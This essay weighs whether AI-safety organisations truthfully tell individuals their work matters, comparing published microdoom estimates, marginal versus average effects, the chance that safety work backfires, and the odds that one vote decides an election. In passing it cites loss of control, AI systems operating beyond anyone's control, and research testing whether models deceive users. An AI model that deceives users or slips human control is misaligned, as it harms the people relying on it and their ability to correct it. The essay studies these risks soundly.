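# Is it accurate to tell individuals that their efforts matter for AI safety?

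## What does "your work can make a difference" claim?

An efficacy message tells people that their own action can or will help with a problem. Organisations that worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish many such messages. Here are three, written for a student, a professional and a member of the public.

- Students read in 80,000 Hours' *Can one person make a difference?*, a chapter of a career guide, that "one person can make a difference", though perhaps only by an unconventional route.
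- Professionals who visit the home page of 80,000 Hours, the nonprofit behind that guide, read: "You don't need a technical background to make a big difference."
- Members of the public read in ControlAI's *How You Can Help*, from a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that every call, email and letter to a politician "makes a massive difference".

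A reader can take "a difference" in several ways, and the same message may be true on one of them and false on another.

### The work, the danger and the people in charge

AI safety work is anything people do to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Technical safety work employs scientists and engineers at the large AI companies, in universities and at independent nonprofits, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*. Some run experiments on existing models, testing whether a model can deceive its users or looking inside it for the reasons behind an answer. Others prove theorems about systems that nobody has built yet. The field also has jobs outside research. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a May 2026 interview that many organisations in the field name operations staff (managers, accountants, recruiters) among their worst shortages,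 and that the field also needs people in communications and government.

The top danger on 80,000 Hours' list is that people will build very powerful AI before they know how to control it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-initiated review by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems could not yet cause this but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working on their own.

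In its worst form, loss of control is an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Permanence matters because humanity could recover from a temporary loss.

Nobody knows how probable such a catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023, the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The audience at the paper's own event, held at Harvard University, gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. The gap probably reflects who chose to attend, along with changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress. Still, people who put the risk at 5% will disagree with people who put it at 50% about how much a given piece of safety work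 is worth.

Few people decide how AI develops. Bengio and colleagues report that a company needs hundreds of millions of dollars to build a leading system from scratch. This leaves the main technical choices to a small number of firms. Governments can constrain those firms, but at the start of 2026 most risk management was still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. Donors and foundations also have influence, because they pay for much of the work outside the companies. Todd gives the example of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter.

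A student, an accountant and a letter-writer hold none of this power directly. Any change they make comes mostly through someone who does. A company has to adopt the safety technique, or a legislator has to act on the letter.

### Margins, counterfactuals and averages

Several terms recur in discussions of how much difference one person makes. Examples from medicine are useful here because 80,000 Hours examined the career of one doctor, Greg Lewis, in some detail.

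The *marginal effect* of an effort is what changes when one more person, hour or letter is added to those already there. When 80,000 Hours compared countries, ill health fell steeply as the number of doctors rose from a low level, then hardly fell at all above 150 per 100,000 people. The UK has about 320. A country's doctors can therefore matter a great deal as a group while the next one to qualify adds rather little, so it is a mistake to infer the importance of joining a profession from the importance of the whole profession.

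The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the person not acted. A student who wins a place at medical school usually takes it from another applicant, who would also have become a doctor. The number of doctors stays the same, so the student adds only the difference in skill between the two of them. *Replaceability* is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. After allowing for effects like this, Lewis estimated that an average UK doctor adds about 100 years of healthy life over a career, which 80,000 Hours converts into roughly three lives saved. The true figure could be much lower, and 80,000 Hours doubts that it is more than ten times higher.

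*Expected value* is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. A 90% chance of helping 100 people has an expected value of 90 people helped, the same as a certainty of helping 90. A one-in-a-thousand chance of helping 90,000 people also has an expected value of 90, though in that case usually nobody gets help.

In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, a few cases hold most of the total, so the average is far above the typical case. David Nalin, an American physiologist, showed that cholera patients could drink a sugar and salt solution and do almost as well as patients on a drip. 80,000 Hours credits the treatment with saving over 50 million lives. It credits Nalin himself with about 500,000, a counterfactual adjustment of 99%, on the guess that somebody else would have found the treatment five months later. Suppose Nalin is grouped with 999 average doctors who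 save three lives each. The average for the group is 503 lives, though all but one of its members save three. Telling a randomly chosen doctor from this group to expect to save 503 lives would use the correct average but describe very poorly what will probably happen.

### Four readings

Bengio and colleagues write that decisions by "developers, governments, communities, and individuals" will shape the course of AI. This can be true of individuals taken together without being true of any one of them. "Your effort matters" has the same ambiguity, and a speaker might mean at least four things by it.

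1. *A possible difference.* The effort could change the outcome. There is some realistic course of events in which it does.
2. *An expected difference.* The effort changes the outcome on average, when each possible result counts in proportion to its probability.
3. *A likely difference.* The effort will probably change the outcome.
4. *Participation in a joint effort.* The person belongs to a group whose work matters, whether or not the result would have been different without that person.

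80,000 Hours defines making a difference in a footnote as promoting "total expected wellbeing", so its claim is about the expected difference. Readers who skip the footnote may well think it means their work is likely to make a difference.

A lottery shows how much these claims can differ. Suppose Anna holds one of a million tickets in a lottery with a single prize of £3 million. Her ticket could win, so it makes a possible difference to her fortune. It also makes an expected difference, because its expected value is £3 million divided by a million, or £3. But her chance of winning is only one in a million, so it would be false to tell her that the ticket will probably make her rich. Raising the prize to £3 billion would raise the ticket's expected value to £3,000 without changing her chance of winning.

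If Anna joins a syndicate that holds 600,000 of the million tickets and shares any winnings, the syndicate has a 60% chance of winning. Its members, including Anna, can truthfully say "we will probably win". But her own ticket still contributes only one chance in a million, so it is still false to tell her "your ticket will probably win it for us".

In some joint efforts, one person's share adds nothing. If it takes five people to push a car out of the mud and seven are pushing, any one of them could stop and the car would still come out. This is a threshold case, in which nothing changes until enough people act. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) shows that in a group that needs M contributors, one more contribution alters the result only when exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. Otherwise the group fails or succeeds regardless. A member's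 expected gain from contributing is therefore the loss she would expect from the group's failure, multiplied by the probability that her contribution is decisive, minus what she gives up by contributing. On the participation reading, all seven people got the car out, but on the other readings, no single one of them made a difference once it is clear that seven are pushing.

### How large, and for the better?

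On any of these readings, the claim leaves the size of the difference open. "A difference" could mean changing the risk by one in a billion or by one in ten. "Big" and "massive" commit the speaker to more, but not to an exact size. The size also depends on who is reading. Qureshi, introducing the interview with Todd, remarks that a fresh graduate and a senior government official have "wildly different leverage", and both may read the same web page. Todd said that nobody can guarantee a good outcome but that people can do a lot at the margin to make one "significantly more likely". This is a claim about expected difference and it does indicate a size, but it is unclear whether that size applies to one person's work or to everybody's.

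It also matters whether the difference is for the better, because safety work can do harm. 80,000 Hours lists "a real risk of doing harm" among the drawbacks of technical research. People who want experience may take jobs that speed up the development of more powerful AI, and some researchers believe that other researchers' strategies increase existential risk. A project with one chance in a thousand of preventing a disaster and the same chance of causing an equally bad one could change the outcome, but its expected value would be zero.

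Organisations that recruit people agree that individual effort matters but disagree about which kind. MATS, which runs a ten-week research fellowship, writes that ambitious people from many backgrounds and career stages "can meaningfully contribute to this work". PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the race towards more powerful systems, tells its readers that "Your actions matter more than you think." But PauseAI's *Take action* advises most beginners in alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) to consider moving to advocacy, because without a pause they would not have time to become useful.

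### A difference to what?

"Difference" can refer to three separate outcomes. The first is averting a catastrophe. The second is changing an intermediate result, such as a research paper, a vote in parliament or a company's testing rules, which may or may not later affect whether a catastrophe happens. The third is helping particular people.

ControlAI says that most politicians do not know that AI could cause extinction and are not working on a ban, and it asks people to write letters to change that. This would be an intermediate step towards preventing extinction. Elsewhere on the page, ControlAI writes that "We can prevent extinction if we act now", which is about the final outcome and what all of us can do, not what one person can do. One letter might well inform one politician. But a reader who combines the two claims will conclude that one letter makes extinction noticeably less likely,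 which neither claim supports.

People can count intermediate results. ControlAI reports that in little more than a year it briefed over 200 parliamentarians, won support from more than 110 UK lawmakers for its view that superintelligence is a national security threat, and prompted two debates in the House of Lords. BlueDot, which runs courses for people who want to enter the field, advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. A debate and a job are both real changes, though BlueDot's figure depends on its own view of which roles are impactful. Nobody can count averted catastrophes, because a year without a disaster looks the same whether somebody prevented one or none was coming.

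Helping particular people is the least ambitious outcome and often the most certain. Bengio and colleagues describe harms that AI already does to identifiable victims, including fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Someone who helps a neighbour spot a fraudulent message before she sends money has very likely made a difference to her, though this has almost no effect, if any, on the probability of human extinction.

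A person's chance of averting a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that it would have happened without them. If that chance is 5%, the researchers' median estimate, even someone who could remove the whole risk alone would probably avert nothing, although the expected difference would be enormous. Even at the Harvard audience's 50.5%, one person would have to remove practically all of the risk to be more likely than not to avert a catastrophe. "You will probably prevent a catastrophe" is therefore false for a student and, on most estimates of the risk, for the head of an AI company too. "Your work can make a difference" could still be a claim about the expected difference, which several people have tried to estimate.

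## How much does one more safety researcher change the risk?

Published estimates of the chance that one more safety researcher would avert a catastrophe range from about one in 20,000 to about one in 100 million. They are informal calculations that each multiply a handful of guesses, and some were made by people deciding what to do with their own careers. The spread can be traced to particular guesses.

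The *microdoom* is a convenient unit, equal to a one-in-a-million change in the probability of existential catastrophe. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9.9999% averts one microdoom. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, though there is a 999,999-in-a-million chance that it saves nobody.

### Diminishing returns

One early estimate dates from a time when its author put the whole field at 350 people. Suppose that 100,000 people worked on AI safety, and that this would make the risk 20 percentage points lower than if nobody did (30% instead of 50%, for example). Suppose also that each newcomer adds less than the one before, perhaps because earlier recruits have taken the best projects. A logarithm has this shape, and the following formula reproduces the author's result:

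risk removed by N people = 20 points × ln(1 + N) ÷ ln(1 + 100,000)

A logarithm grows by about the same amount each time N doubles, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 people removes as much risk as going from 10,000 to 20,000. It takes between 16 and 17 doublings to get from one person to 100,000, and each removes about 1.2 points. The 351st person adds the difference between the values for 351 and 350:

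20 points × ln(352 ÷ 351) ÷ ln(100,001) = 20 × 0.002845 ÷ 11.51 = 0.0049 points

That is 49 microdooms, or about one chance in 20,000 of averting a catastrophe.

For N = 350, the formula gives a risk reduction of 10.2 percentage points, which means the first 350 people had already removed half of all the risk that 100,000 could remove. Anyone who accepts the estimate of 49 microdooms also has to accept this, and many people who worry about AI would not.

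The field has also grown. In September 2025, by one count, it had about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. With 1,100 people in the formula, one more career averts about 16 microdooms. The estimate is lower only because nearly three times as many people are already doing the work.

Even 1,100 is probably too low. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses academics who do similar research under another name, and at least some Chinese groups. It also overcounts in places. For example, it includes 25 staff at a Cambridge centre, where one staff member estimates that perhaps a quarter work on the relevant risks. Conference papers also suggest that many people work outside the known organisations. A team used a language model to classify papers accepted at three large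 machine-learning conferences, and the model labelled 999 of those from 2026 as safety papers. Of the 954 whose text the team could retrieve, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the team's list. If the true workforce is 5,000, one more person averts 3.5 microdooms.

The 20-point cut matters just as much, and it is purely an assumption. If 100,000 people would lower the risk by only 2 points, one more career at today's count of 1,100 averts about 1.6 microdooms. The estimate's author concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom in every version of the model, but at today's count this holds only if 100,000 people would lower the risk by at least 1.3 points.

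Safety researchers also can't remove more risk than there is. The models assume a risk above 20%, as their author states. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting real events) put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. If 100,000 people could remove all of that risk, one more would avert 0.3 microdooms.

Returns may not diminish at all. One brilliant researcher might achieve nothing alone but succeed with an organisation of a hundred, in which case some later recruits would add more than earlier ones. The early estimate also has a linear version, in which growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each person averts about 10 microdooms regardless of how many have already joined. Nobody has the data to determine whether returns diminish, stay constant or increase.

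### The average researcher and the typical one

Some researchers reduce the risk more than others. The same author modelled this with a heavy-tailed distribution in which 10% of the people produce 90% of the effect. Suppose the 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, an average of 286 microdooms each. Under this distribution, 35 of them account for nine of those points, or about 2,570 microdooms each, and the other 315 account for the remaining point, or about 32 each.

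The author's simulation gives these values:

| Position in the field | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| Median | 31 |
| 80th percentile | 106 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is above the 90th percentile, so more than 90% of researchers contribute less than the average. The example of David Nalin and the 999 ordinary doctors has the same problem.

The mean is the right estimate of expected contribution for a newcomer who has no information about where in the distribution they will fall, because they can treat themselves as a random draw. Most people have some information, however. A student with published research and a place on a leading doctoral programme has reason to expect to contribute more than a student with neither, and both will learn more about where they are likely to fall in their first years of work. Even for someone with no information,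 the median is a better guide than the mean to what will probably happen.

Another problem is that the 286 microdooms are an average effect, calculated by dividing up the credit for everything the field has done. A recruit's marginal effect is only the difference that one more person makes to what the field does. In the logarithmic model with 350 people, the average is 291 microdooms and the marginal effect is 49, about a sixth as much. If the 16 microdooms for today's newcomer are the mean of a distribution with the same heavy tail, the median newcomer averts about 1.7.

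### A deliberately sceptical calculation

In April 2026 a first-year university student published a calculation of the value of one more early-career researcher. The student was choosing between safety research and starting a company to give away the profits, and used inputs meant to be pessimistic.

1. *The risk.* The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
2. *The working life.* The student would graduate in 2029 and expected AI to overtake human researchers around 2033, which leaves 3.6 years. Beginners produce less than the average researcher, so these years count as 1.7 years of average work.
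3. *The share of the total.* The whole field produces about 15,000 such years. Adding 1.7 increases the total by 0.011%, or 0.00016 of a doubling.
4. *The effectiveness of research.* Each doubling of the field's total effort cuts the risk by 5% of whatever it was, so from 0.75% to about 0.71%.
5. *Replaceability.* Only 30% of the student's work is work that nobody else would have done.

Multiplying these together gives 0.0075 × 0.05 × 0.00016 × 0.3, which is about one in 54 million, or 0.018 microdooms.

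The student then multiplied this chance by the number of people who would die or never be born. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, about 165 billion people would be born in expectation. The student halved this to account for the chance that humanity would recover from the catastrophe, then added the people now alive, which gives roughly 90 billion. A one-in-54-million chance of saving 90 billion people is equivalent to saving about 1,700 lives in expectation.

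The student's own total was $13.6 million, valuing each life at the roughly $4,000 that a highly effective health charity needs to save one. That is 3,400 lives and implies a chance of about one in 26 million. The stated inputs don't explain this factor of two, but either way the chance is roughly one in tens of millions. The student then allowed for the possibility that AI will soon end poverty or kill everyone, which makes a donation to a health charity today worth about 74% of its face value. This raised the equivalent donation to $18.4 million, or about $5.1 million per year of work.

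Using the student's own numbers, someone could truthfully tell them that a year of safety research does as much expected good as donating $5 million, and also that it will almost certainly not avert a catastrophe. The $5 million figure is this large because it counts the 90 billion people. Counting only the 8 billion now alive reduces it to about $450,000 a year but doesn't change the chance of averting a catastrophe.

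In May 2026 the student published a correction. The 0.75% was supposed to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but a member pointed out that the group's estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that did not exist, and could not say where the 0.75% had come from. Changing only the risk, to 25%, raises the chance to about one in 1.6 million and the equivalent donation to roughly $170 million a year. The student now endorses the calculation only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. It still serves that purpose, because 0.75% is about twice the superforecasters' figure.

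The student's original estimate of 0.018 microdooms is about 860 times smaller than the logarithmic model's 16, for three reasons. Each doubling of effort lowers risk by 0.0375 percentage points in the student's model and 1.2 in the logarithmic model, a factor of 32. A newcomer adds one part in 8,800 to the field in the student's model and one part in 1,100 in the logarithmic model, a factor of eight. The student also allows for replaceability, which the logarithmic model leaves out, and this accounts for the remaining factor of a little over three.

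### A year per life, or five minutes

Another estimate from April 2026 is of how long a safety researcher has to work to save one life. Its author wanted a low, a middle and a high case, but gave up on the high one, in which people live until the heat death of the universe.

In the low case, the author counts only people now alive and assumes that extinction would come in 30 years and that they would lose 83 billion years of life. A field of 10,000 researchers works for 20 years and has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%. This saves 8.3 million years of life in expectation, or about 40 for each year that a researcher works. The author treats 40 years as one life, so a year of research saves about one life in expectation. That is slightly worse than giving £3,000 a year to an effective charity, which saves 1.2 lives on the author's figures.

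In the middle case, extinction is ten years away and 500 billion years of life are at stake. A field of 2,500 researchers works for five years and has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5%. Each researcher then saves a million years of life per year of work, which is equivalent to 25,000 lives, or one life for every five minutes of work.

The two cases differ by a factor of about 24,000. Most of the difference comes from the field's assumed effect on the risk, which is 250 times larger in the middle case. The years of life at stake contribute a factor of six, and the size of the field and the length of the effort contribute a factor of four each.

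This calculation leans toward a high estimate of one researcher's effect in two ways. It divides the field's effect by the number of people in it, which gives the average effect per person rather than the marginal effect of adding one more. It also treats "lowering the risk by 5%" as five percentage points. If the author meant 5% of a 5% risk, the result would be 20 times smaller.

In terms of averting a catastrophe, the estimates compare as follows.

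| Estimate for one career | Microdooms averted | Chance of averting a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model, 350 people, 20-point cut | 49 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Logarithmic model, 1,100 people, 20-point cut | 16 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Life-years estimate, middle case | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Logarithmic model, 1,100 people, 2-point cut | 1.6 | 1 in 630,000 |
| Student's calculation with a 25% risk | 0.6 | 1 in 1.6 million |
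| Student's calculation with a 0.75% risk | 0.018 | 1 in 54 million |
| Life-years estimate, low case | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

Even the estimate in the top row, from an author who wanted to show how valuable the work is, implies a 19,999 in 20,000 chance that the extra researcher averts nothing.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

Some of the inputs come from data and others are guesses.

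| Input | Values used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | 350 to 10,000 people | Staff counts for the smaller figures, guesses about growth for the larger ones |
| Size of the risk | 0.38% to 25% | Surveys and forecasts |
| Effect of research on the risk | 5% of the risk per doubling, or 2 to 20 points in all | None |
| Output of a beginner | 30% of the average | Publication counts at Norwegian universities |
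| Work nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
| People at stake | 8 to 90 billion | Population data, plus guesses about other causes of extinction and about recovery |

Even the better inputs, such as the Norwegian figure, are only distantly related to the risk. A 1989 study found that the most productive half of researchers wrote almost 85% of the publications, so the other half wrote about 15%, or 30% of the overall average per person. The student assumed that beginners belong to the less productive half. But a publication is an intermediate result, and some publications on AI safety presumably have no effect on the risk.

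The most important unknown is how much research affects the risk. The figure of 5% per doubling comes from an online discussion in which somebody suggested a range of 5% to 10%, to correct an earlier estimate that had confused average and marginal effects. The suggestion was sensible, but it was not a measurement. It is hard to see how anyone could measure the effect, since that would require comparing worlds with more and less safety research and seeing which ended badly.

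Professional modellers have the same difficulty. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, launched a fund in 2026 that uses a model to divide donations among causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lists how much particular projects can reduce extinction risk as one of the model's uncertain assumptions.

Expert opinion provides a rough check. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on the organisation's research, Clatterbuck (2024) reported that people who study existential risk typically expect an effective project to remove between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year for 20 years, or $4 million in total, the experts' range comes to between 0.04 and 4 microdooms per career. This lies between the student's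 original figure and the logarithmic model's 16, and is probably the most reasonable range to use. But it applies to projects that work, and it rests on the opinions of people who chose to make the subject their career.

### Should anyone take the numbers literally?

Holden Karnofsky objected to estimates of this kind in 2011, when he worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He argued that ranking options by an explicit formula is usually a mistake when the inputs are mostly guesses. In his view, a rough estimate has to be combined with what experience suggests about similar projects, and the rougher the estimate, the less weight it deserves. He thought most people who tried to correct for this did not correct nearly enough, even when their adjustments looked very conservative. In his experience, the longer GiveWell examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

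A simple example shows how strong the correction can be. Suppose charitable projects usually do about 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. A careful study of one project gives an estimate of 10 units, with an error whose standard deviation is also 1. If the projects' benefits and the study's error both follow bell curves, Bayes' rule gives the two sources equal weight and the best estimate is 5.5. Suppose instead that a rough calculation gives 1,000 units, with an error whose standard deviation is 1,000. The calculation's result is 100 times the study's, but it gets a weight of only about one in a million, so the best estimate rises from 1 to just 1.001.

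The strength of Karnofsky's objection depends on the bell curve. Anyone who believes that a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest, as Nalin's discovery was, should give a high estimate more weight. The objection shows that we can learn little from a figure such as $5 million a year until we know how often such figures turn out to be right, not that the true value of safety research is small. GiveWell can sometimes check its estimates, because researchers can measure whether fewer children die in places where people received mosquito nets, but nobody can make a similar check for averted catastrophes.

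Anyone comparing several careers faces a related problem, known as the optimizer's curse. The option with the highest estimate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it mostly guards against this by adjusting key inputs sceptically, and concedes that it has room to improve. The student tried something similar by choosing low values, but those values were still guesses.

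The best reply to Karnofsky is that deciding without a model may be no better. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities argued that people who do this still rely on assumptions about probabilities and values, but hidden ones, and that there is little reason to think these are more accurate. Writing the numbers down lets other people see what drives the answer and object to it. For example, a forecaster was able to correct the 0.75% because the student had published it instead of simply feeling that the risk was "pretty low".

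I think both sides are right about different uses of the estimates. The models are useful for working out what someone must believe for safety work to look very valuable or nearly worthless. They are much less useful as a source of facts about a career. An adviser who told students they could do $5 million worth of good a year would be presenting a product of guesses as a measurement.

### Could one more researcher raise the risk?

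None of the calculations above includes the possibility that safety research increases the risk, but some people in the field think it can.

Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. Techniques for inspecting a model and making it behave as intended also make it easier to sell, which helps the company build the next one. Findings about a dangerous ability can inspire other researchers to develop it. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to commercial work. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which critics call safety-washing.

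Safety research could also do harm outside the companies. Promising results may give officials a false sense of security, and weak research takes up money and attention that better research could have used. Some people think early warnings about AI encouraged the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so sped up AI development.

These mechanisms are plausible, but Ellen doesn't estimate how large their effects are. A technique that makes chatbots more useful may well have sped up the development of more powerful systems. But nobody has measured how much this increased the risk or how much the research reduced it, so it is not known which effect was larger.

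A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied to Ellen that working at such a company can be the best career step for some people. The organisation thought a leading but careful AI project could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and that many roles there might mainly reduce risk. Another respondent argued that if a safety-minded candidate turned down a job, the company would fill it anyway, probably with someone who cares less about safety, so the safety-washing would continue and its staff would become less cautious.

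This last reply proves less than it seems to. If someone else would have done the same work, most of the harm would have happened anyway, but so would most of the good. Replaceability therefore makes a person's effect smaller without showing whether it is good or bad. The point about caution is stronger because it concerns a real difference between the two candidates. Ellen answered that it is a mistake to consider one person's decision in isolation, since a whole community that refused such jobs would send a signal that one applicant can't.

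People who fund safety work take seriously the possibility that it could do harm. A fund for AI-risk projects says in *Our grantmaking process* that it tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious damage. It is particularly concerned about work that speeds up AI or could easily be used for safety-washing. Its assessors score applications from −5 to +5.

### What a chance of harm does to the estimate

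The arithmetic is short. Let *e* be the chance that a piece of work has any effect on the risk, and *q* the chance that the effect, if there is one, is good. If a good effect lowers the risk by *b* and a bad one raises it by *h*, then:

expected reduction in risk = e × (q × b − (1 − q) × h)

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a public model for comparing charitable projects in which AI projects have a substantial default chance of making things worse. Users recorded that, by default, a very large AI project has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 973 would change nothing, 19 would lower the risk and 8 would raise it. The expected reduction in risk is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.0165 times the size of a good effect.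 Without any chance of harm it would be 0.0189, so on these settings the chance of harm lowers the expected reduction by only 13%.

That mild result depends on assuming that bad effects are small. If they are as large as good ones, the chance of harm reduces the expected benefit by 43%, and if they are more than 2.3 times as large, the project does more harm than good in expectation. The defaults are also assumptions rather than findings. When a user asked why the very large project was more likely to fail than a small one, a developer at Rethink Priorities agreed with the user's reasoning and added that people should take all the default assumptions lightly.

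In one scenario that Clatterbuck presented, the expected benefit could disappear more easily. The work has a 20% chance of having any effect, and the effect is good only 55% of the time. She assumes that bad effects are smaller than good ones. If they were equally large, the expected reduction would fall from 11% of a good effect to 2%, and if bad effects were 1.2 times as large as good ones, they would cancel almost all of the benefit.

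The same arithmetic applies to one researcher. Suppose a career averts 16 microdooms if the work turns out well. The table shows the expected number averted after accounting for the chance that the work turns out badly.

| Chance that the work helps | Harm half as large | Harm equally large | Harm twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.6 | 12.8 | 11.2 |
| 70% | 8.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 | −8 |

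A negative number means that the researcher adds to the risk in expectation. Someone who is 90% sure that safety research helps can mostly ignore the possibility of harm, because the figure of 16 is so rough. For someone who is only 60% sure, that possibility matters more than most of the inputs discussed in the published calculations.

Running a more elaborate model does not easily settle the matter either. Rethink Priorities ran its calculation 150,000 times with randomly drawn inputs and averaged the results. When it allowed for a long future, the average for projects to reduce existential risk swung between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, because a few extreme cases outweighed all the others. The average stabilized only after billions of runs, and even then it relied on the assumption that the inputs are independent. If projects are more likely to backfire in the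 circumstances where humanity would have had the largest future, the expected value could be massively negative.

Attitudes to harm also matter. In an expected value calculation, causing a catastrophe is exactly as bad as failing to prevent one, but many people don't weigh the two equally. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a risky project against existential risk has a very high expected value, but it is worse than doing nothing if the decision-maker gives even a little extra weight to having no effect or doing harm. A more cautious project, which is more likely to have an effect and more likely to do good if it does, is still better than doing nothing if that extra weight is small, but not if it is moderate.

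The effect also depends on the job. Proofs about systems nobody has built yet are hard to sell, while a method that makes today's chatbots more obedient can improve a company's product within weeks. In policy work, as Rethink Priorities points out, one badly judged action can damage the prospects of everyone else lobbying the same government. An estimate for "one more safety researcher" averages over all these jobs, some of which may increase the risk.

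## Is a tiny chance of averting catastrophe enough to say that effort matters?

Every published estimate implies that one more safety researcher will almost certainly not avert a catastrophe. People who defend the work usually reply that a very small chance can be worth more than a sure thing if enough depends on it. In terms of expected value, a chance *p* of a good worth *V* beats a certain good worth *g* whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *g*. A donor who wants to maximise expected value should therefore prefer averting one microdoom, which saves 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation, to saving one life for certain.

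The stakes can be much larger than 8 billion lives. David Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes a well-known calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to criticise it. Bostrom put the loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 lives (10 million billion), even without space colonies or digital minds. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one chance in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives. The lowest published estimate of a safety researcher's chance of averting catastrophe over a whole career is also one in 100 million.

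### The chance that one vote decides an election

Voting is a useful test of this reasoning because statisticians can estimate the probability that one vote decides an election from polls and past results. One vote changes who becomes US president only if the voter's state is necessary for victory and the vote in that state is tied. Gelman, Silver and Edlin multiplied the probability that a state would be necessary by the probability of a tie there if it was, in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (2009). They used 10,000 simulated elections, based on polls from a week before the 2008 election. Exact ties were too rare to count, so they fitted a curve to the simulated margins in each state and used its height at zero.

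The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and less than 1 in 100 billion in Washington, DC.

If the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $100 better off, the total benefit would be $30 billion. An average vote for that candidate would then be worth $500 to the country in expectation, and a vote in New Mexico would be worth $3,000. The New Mexico voter's own share is a thousandth of a cent, so voting makes no sense for personal financial gain but can be a good way to help other people. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) concludes that concern for others can make it rational for a typical person to vote even in a large election.

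An analyst who publishes as pakremp repeated the calculation for 2016. The last column below applies the same assumed benefit of $100 per citizen.

| State | Chance that the state is necessary | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance that one vote decides | Expected benefit of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million | $30,000 |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million | $15,000 |
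| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | $1,500 |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion | $4 |
| Wyoming | under 1% | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 30 billion | $1 |

In the same election, a vote in New Hampshire is worth 30,000 times more than a vote in Wyoming. Gelman tells voters in Ohio and Florida that it is rational to vote, and voters in Utah and Wyoming that "maybe it's not worth your time", unless they care about a close local race.

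Some theorists have produced far lower probabilities by treating voters as biased coins whose bias is known exactly. *Utilitarianism and voting* points out that one such model puts the chance of an electoral upset below 1 in 10^2652, though upsets happen. Toby Ord, in *Casting the decisive vote*, gives a simple lower limit. If the forecast of the vote share has a single peak and the election is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of being decisive can't be much lower than 1 in *n*, where *n* is the number of voters. In Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), a reader gives the exact limit as 1/*n* multiplied by twice the underdog's chance of winning, so if the underdog has a 10% chance, the limit is a fifth of 1/*n*.

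The total benefit of a better government grows with the number of citizens, while the chance that one vote is decisive shrinks with the number of voters. These effects roughly cancel, so a vote in a competitive election does about as much good as the better candidate would do for one average citizen. A safety career can look so much more valuable than a vote mainly because AI safety has far fewer contributors for each person affected, perhaps a few thousand for 8 billion people. But an electorate can certainly change the government, whereas nobody knows how much safety researchers can change the risk.

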